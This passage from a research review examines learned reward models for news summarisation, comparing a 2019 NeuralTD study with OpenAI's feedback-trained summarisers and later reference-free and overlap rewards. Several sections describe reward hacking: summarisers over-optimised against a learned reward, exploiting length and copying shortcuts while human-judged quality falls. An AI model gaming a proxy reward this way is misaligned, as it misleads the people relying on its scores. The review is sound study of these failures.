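A system could maximise the bonus alone by copying the first three sentences, which is exactly what lead-3 does. Rating lead-3 alongside the other systems would therefore have been the obvious way to find out what the learned reward added, but the test didn't include it. Some signs suggest that NeuralTD stayed close to lead-3. The Refresh paper reports ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores of 39.6, 17.7 and 36.2 for its own version of the lead baseline, and NeuralTD's are 39.6, 18.1 and 36.5. In *SummEval*, lead-3 averages 87 words, about the length of NeuralTD's summaries. Different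 sentences can produce similar averages, so these figures are only suggestive.

Lead-3 would have been a serious competitor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained labellers scored CNN/DailyMail summaries out of 7. Lead-3 received 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54. Part of the gap came from length, since lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Lead-3's score rose by 0.34 points with each additional 100 characters, so at the references' length it would score an estimated 5.68, still slightly ahead.

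Stiennon and colleagues were surprised enough to check the judgements themselves. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had preferred lead-3 to the reference by at least three points. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the site had written its highlights for people who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The experts in *SummEval* also scored lead-3 above the references on all four qualities they rated, including relevance (4.14 against 3.77) and coherence (4.16 against 3.26). They scored lead-3 higher on relevance and coherence than the three other extractive systems they rated.

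The Refresh paper found the opposite. Five people ranked four summaries of each of 20 articles, and they put the lead baseline first 11% of the time, Refresh 35% and the references 39%. In a separate test, people answered 66% of questions about an article correctly after reading only its Refresh summary, and 36% after reading only the lead baseline. The questions came from the reference summaries, which favours a system trained to match references, but the rankings don't have that problem. If Refresh beats the lead baseline and NeuralTD beats Refresh, then NeuralTD probably beats the baseline too.

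That chain combines two small studies with different raters. The lead baseline in the Refresh study used four sentences for Daily Mail articles and averaged 106 words, which may have counted against it. Stiennon and colleagues' study and *SummEval* covered more articles, but neither had people rate Refresh or NeuralTD. It remains unclear whether NeuralTD's summaries were better than the first three sentences of the article.

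The paper's abstract says that people also preferred the new summaries to those of the best supervised systems, but all the competitors in the human tests had used reinforcement learning on ROUGE. The claim about supervised systems rests on earlier studies in which Refresh and ExtAbsRL did better than a supervised system by Abigail See and co-workers. Refresh had a clear advantage, but ExtAbsRL's was slight. Chen and Bansal's raters preferred its summaries for relevance 137 times and the supervised system's 120 times, with 43 ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

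### How far did the systems do without references?

The paper is subtitled "Learning to Summarise Without References", and its conclusion contrasts the ratings of 2,500 summaries with the 287,000 pairs of articles and reference summaries that other systems needed. That would be about a 115-fold reduction.

The claim is largely accurate for NeuralTD. Once Böhm and colleagues had the reward, the system needed only the article. References played a part only indirectly. They made up a fifth of the rated summaries, and the systems that wrote the rest had learned from the 287,000 pairs. Someone without any references would first need another source of summaries worth rating.

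The saving would be more impressive if NeuralTD had beaten lead-3, which needs neither ratings nor references. The comparison also equates one rated summary with one reference. Writing a summary usually takes more work than rating one, but here the news sites had already written the highlights, while the ratings required paid workers. Learning from ratings makes more sense where nobody has written summaries yet.

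The claim doesn't hold for ExtAbsRL. Chen and Bansal matched each sentence of a reference summary with the most similar sentence in the article. They trained the extractor to pick those article sentences and the rewriter to turn them into the reference sentences. They began reinforcement learning only after this training, because they found it infeasible to train the whole system from a random start. Böhm and colleagues kept the pre-trained rewriter, so their abstractive system still depended on the full set of pairs, and the ratings replaced only the ROUGE reward.

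Böhm and colleagues also made the system stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, because the original ExtAbsRL produced summaries of about that length. This kept the comparison fair, since people often favour longer summaries. But a new article has no reference, and the paper doesn't specify whether the limit applied only in training or also when the system wrote the summaries that people rated. A fixed limit, or one based on the article's length, would not have required a reference.

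## Has the result held up in later work?

When Böhm and colleagues published their paper in September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were running a similar experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they call the Böhm paper concurrent work and credit it with a more detailed investigation of the reward and the summariser on CNN/DailyMail. They focused on scale, using GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, both as the summariser and as the starting point for the reward model. Labellers picked the best of four candidate summaries of a news article or Reddit post, and the largest runs used 60,000 of these choices.

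The reward model processed the source and the summary as one text, so it could compare them word by word, which the frozen BERT vectors didn't allow. The team also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the summariser in training gives to summary y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it. The more training has raised a summary's probability, the more the penalty lowers its score. This keeps the summariser's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from.

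Labellers also kept judging new summaries during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing collection. This addresses a weakness Böhm and colleagues had found in their own reward model, which was trained on few bad summaries and barely learned to give them low scores. In 64% of cases on Reddit posts and 65% on news, people preferred the model trained with fresh labels to one trained on 60,000 labels of the original model's output.

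But the trained summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers liked this, and chose the model's summary over the reference for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They chose it over lead-3, which simply takes the first three sentences of the source, for only 45% and 40%.

Ziegler and colleagues found the wins over the references worrying. Copying keeps a summary accurate. When the researchers checked 30 copied news summaries, 29 made only claims that the article supported, compared with 19 of 30 from a supervised model. However, the labellers may have been using copying as a quick test of accuracy instead of reading closely. When they picked among four Reddit summaries, they agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The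 experiment shows how closely a summariser can learn the labellers' shortcuts, but it doesn't test Böhm and colleagues' main claim because it didn't include a summariser trained on ROUGE.

### The closest large test

In OpenAI's next attempt, Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement, which reached 77% on choices between two summaries. They also gathered labels in large batches, because quality had been hard to control when labels arrived continuously during model training. In total, they collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

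The loss has the same form as Böhm and colleagues' preference loss, and the main differences lie elsewhere.

| | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | 60,000 choices among four summaries | 64,832 choices between two summaries |
| Reward model | Small network on frozen BERT | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Fine-tuned GPT-3-style model, 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters |
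| What the reward trained | Sentence selection | A whole language model | A whole language model |
| Drift penalty | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with ROUGE as the target | Reinforcement learning on each reward | None | Choosing the best of up to 2,048 samples |

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their preference rates by only about five points. The supervised models had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The team couldn't afford to have its labellers write a comparable number of good summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether labellers' time is better spent rating summaries or writing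 them.

The figures most relevant to the claim about ROUGE are how often the summary with the higher score in a pair is also the one a labeller preferred. All pairs in a row come from one 6.7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | Reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Model trained on feedback | 50% | 62% | 60% |

As the summaries improved, ROUGE became no better than chance at picking the summary people preferred. People also found the choices harder, which explains part of the fall, but the reward model still matched a labeller's choices about as well as a second labeller did. With later summarisers, ROUGE diverged further from human preferences. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people substantially preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older fine-tuned systems, although GPT-3's had much lower ROUGE scores.

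Stiennon and colleagues then optimised for each score by sampling up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and keeping the one that scored highest. When they used ROUGE, human-judged quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used any of the reward models. This supports Böhm and colleagues' result on a different dataset and with far better labels, but it isn't an exact repeat, because the experiment didn't use reinforcement learning to train a summariser on ROUGE. The team found that, for its reward models, selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward. If that also holds for ROUGE, this difference in method matters little.

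The reward model could also detect the kind of error in the story about the two boxers. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Some swapped summaries may sound implausible even without the source, but this is still much better evidence that the model is sensitive to meaning than any available for the 2019 reward.

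Model size may have mattered more than the number of labels. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Over the ranges tested, these gains total roughly 3 points for data (8,000 to 64,000 comparisons) and 11 for size (160 million to 13 billion parameters). Böhm and colleagues' frozen encoder may therefore have limited them more than their small set of ratings did.

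The paper by Böhm and colleagues is a precursor of this work, but not its most direct source. Stiennon and colleagues cite both 2019 papers as the most directly related earlier research, but they call the one by Ziegler and colleagues the most similar and describe their own method as an adaptation of it. Ziegler's team had followed a 2017 method that Paul Christiano and co-workers developed for agents in simulated environments. This line of work became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers later used it for chatbots and other general-purpose language models. It is also still used for summarisation. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes applying it to news summaries from a translated CNN/DailyMail. Böhm and colleagues developed the same basic method independently and, unlike Ziegler's team, compared it with ROUGE.

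### What happens when training pushes too hard

Like ROUGE, a learned reward is a proxy, and Stiennon and colleagues measured how it fails. They trained a series of summarisers on an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker drift penalty than the last. At first people liked the summaries better. With further training, predicted preference kept rising while actual preference fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is over-optimisation, the same failure Paulus and colleagues had seen with ROUGE.

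The drift penalty limits the damage. In the final 1.3-billion-parameter model, β was 0.05 and the average log ratio was 18, so the penalty lowered the reward by 0.9 on average. The reward model predicts that a summary scoring 0.9 higher than another will be preferred 71% of the time, so a summary had to score considerably better to offset that much drift.

The larger reward model was less reliable at recognising improvements that made a summary shorter. The team asked people to improve summaries by editing them and checked whether the reward rose. When the edited version was shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time (66.0% in the paper's appendix), while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. When it was longer, the model scored it higher about 89% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward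 model usually gave a reference summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, probably because so many other Reddit posts ask for advice.

Böhm and colleagues didn't run a test of this kind. Their summarisers could only choose sentences, with or without a fixed rewriter, so they had little room to produce strange text. This protected them from the worst effects, but it also means we can't tell from their result how the reward would have held up with a summariser free to write anything. The problem persists with better models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still studies it on the Reddit summarisation task, with a larger reward model in place of human judges.

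### Objections to scoring without references

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue more generally, in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, that a reference-free metric amounts to a text generator. The metric needs only the source and the output, so in principle one can search for the output with the highest score. Using the metric to judge other systems therefore means comparing them with that generator, and a better system would lose points for differing from it.

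Their clearest example is the translation of a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. The metric Prism-src gave the correct translation a lower score (−1.6) than one in which he "has only one powerful cat" (−0.4). For summaries they used QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the other's questions. They built extractive summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries beat every other system on QuestEval but had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores in Bhandari and colleagues' collection.

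NeuralTD does something very similar when it searches each new article for the sentences with the highest learned reward. The argument implies that its summaries can only be as good as that reward, and that the reward can't also be used to judge them. Böhm and colleagues asked people to judge the summaries instead.

The evidence on summaries is weaker than the argument. Deutsch and colleagues measured quality with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much, but a low ROUGE score is weak evidence that a summary is bad. They also criticise QuestEval for scoring nearly all systems above the references, because they assume human-written text is very likely better. In several studies on CNN/DailyMail, human ratings contradicted this assumption. Of the two translation metrics they tested, COMET-QE, which was trained on human judgements and is the closest to Böhm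 and colleagues' reward, scored systems above the references less often.

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared two learned metrics, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of summaries from 16 CNN/DailyMail systems. Both metrics are meant to detect whether a summary is faithful to its article. They correlated more strongly with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE), than with human faithfulness scores (0.36 and 0.38).

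The amount a system copies indicates its faithfulness fairly well when systems differ widely in how much they copy. Density, a measure of copying, ranked 81% of system pairs correctly on its own, as well as the better of the two learned metrics. But among systems that were faithful without much copying, both learned metrics ranked only about 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Training a metric so that density couldn't be predicted from its internal representation raised this to 59%.

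A summariser trained on such a metric would be strongly rewarded for copying, much like Ziegler and colleagues' models, whose labellers apparently relied on the same cue. Durmus and colleagues didn't test Böhm and colleagues' reward, but its near-zero correlation with content scores in the SUPERT test fits their warning that a metric that correlates well on one set of summaries may not do so on another.

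### Word overlap with better references

The most direct challenge to the case against overlap rewards comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025). In *BLEUBERI*, they asked whether BLEU, the word-overlap score from machine translation, could replace a reward model in training language models to follow instructions. BLEU measures the share of an answer's words and word sequences, up to four words long, that also occur in a reference, and it penalises answers that are too short.

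On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had chosen between, always picking the longer answer matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time. BLEU matched them 74.2% of the time when each answer was scored against five references written by language models, while reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters reached 76.7% and 77.6%. BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72%, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer.

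The team then trained three models on 5,000 prompts with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each BLEU score compared an answer with a single reference. People wrote the references for almost half of the prompts in the pool the team drew from. Another language model judged the results on four benchmarks, with these averages:

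| Starting model | Before this training | Supervised | GRPO on a reward model | GRPO on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on the first, fell behind on the second and was slightly ahead on the third, where plain supervised learning beat both. In a small human check, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of them, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator may well have preferred the reward model's answers more often than the BLEU-trained model's.

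These results contradict Böhm and colleagues less than they seem to. CNN/DailyMail offers one reference per article, often a poor one, and Chang and colleagues found that BLEU fails when references are weak. Their models had also learned to write fluently beforehand, while the older networks could produce incoherent text when trained on ROUGE. Any general rule that overlap makes a bad reward now looks doubtful. However, Chang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on mostly writing prompts, and they warn that BLEU works badly for mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

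Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, ran an experiment closer in design to the 2019 one, but with questions and instructions instead of summaries. They trained PrefBERT, a small BERT-style model with 150 million parameters, on 19,000 rated answers and used it as a reward in place of ROUGE-L. PrefBERT doesn't rely on word overlap as ROUGE-L does, but it still needs a reference answer. They also tried a larger reward model that doesn't need one.

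Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. The paper gives overall averages of 3.36 for PrefBERT, 3.31 for ROUGE-L and 3.21 for the untrained model. The PrefBERT figure must be wrong, because it is lower than PrefBERT's average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). With 50 prompts from each dataset, the overall averages should be about 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.20 for ROUGE-L, a larger lead for the learned reward than the paper reports.

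The reference-free reward did worst of the four rewards tested, at 2.55. The model trained on it wrote answers averaging 710 words, compared with 258 for PrefBERT, and the raters found the longer answers bloated. A language model acting as judge rated the two models equally. A reference-free reward did well in Chang and colleagues' experiment, possibly in part because they capped answers at 512 tokens, half of Li and colleagues' limit.

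### Rewards for summarisation since 2025

Recent work on summarisation has mostly kept the idea of training on a score that needs no human-written reference, but has changed where the score comes from. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) sample several summaries of a news article and reward each for its average similarity to the others, measured by BLEURT, a learned metric. Most of the models they trained matched or beat their starting ROUGE scores, and those that got worse were mainly the smallest. ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries, so these results don't show whether readers would like the new summaries better.

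*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) targets factual errors. The method generates pairs of summaries with very similar wording. A pair that differs only in which boxer made the promise would suit it well. Because single factuality metrics are unreliable, it combines votes from several to choose the more accurate summary, and discards pairs on which the metrics disagree strongly. The similar wording should also make it harder for a metric to favour a summary for copying the source. The paper reports consistent gains in factuality for both older and newer models.

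Written rubrics split the judgement into parts. A language model or another checker scores an output on each of several criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y),

where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is its weight, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out. This makes it easier to see why an output scored well, but it doesn't always remove the need for references. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question on the basis of a reference answer.

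*SUMONE* (2026), which condenses the history of an AI agent's work, judges a summary by whether it preserves what matters rather than whether it is good. A second model, kept fixed during training, tries to reconstruct hidden parts of that history. A language-model judge then scores how much of each part the second model recovers and how much of what it writes is correct. The reward is the average of these scores minus a length penalty, without which the best strategy might be to keep nearly everything.
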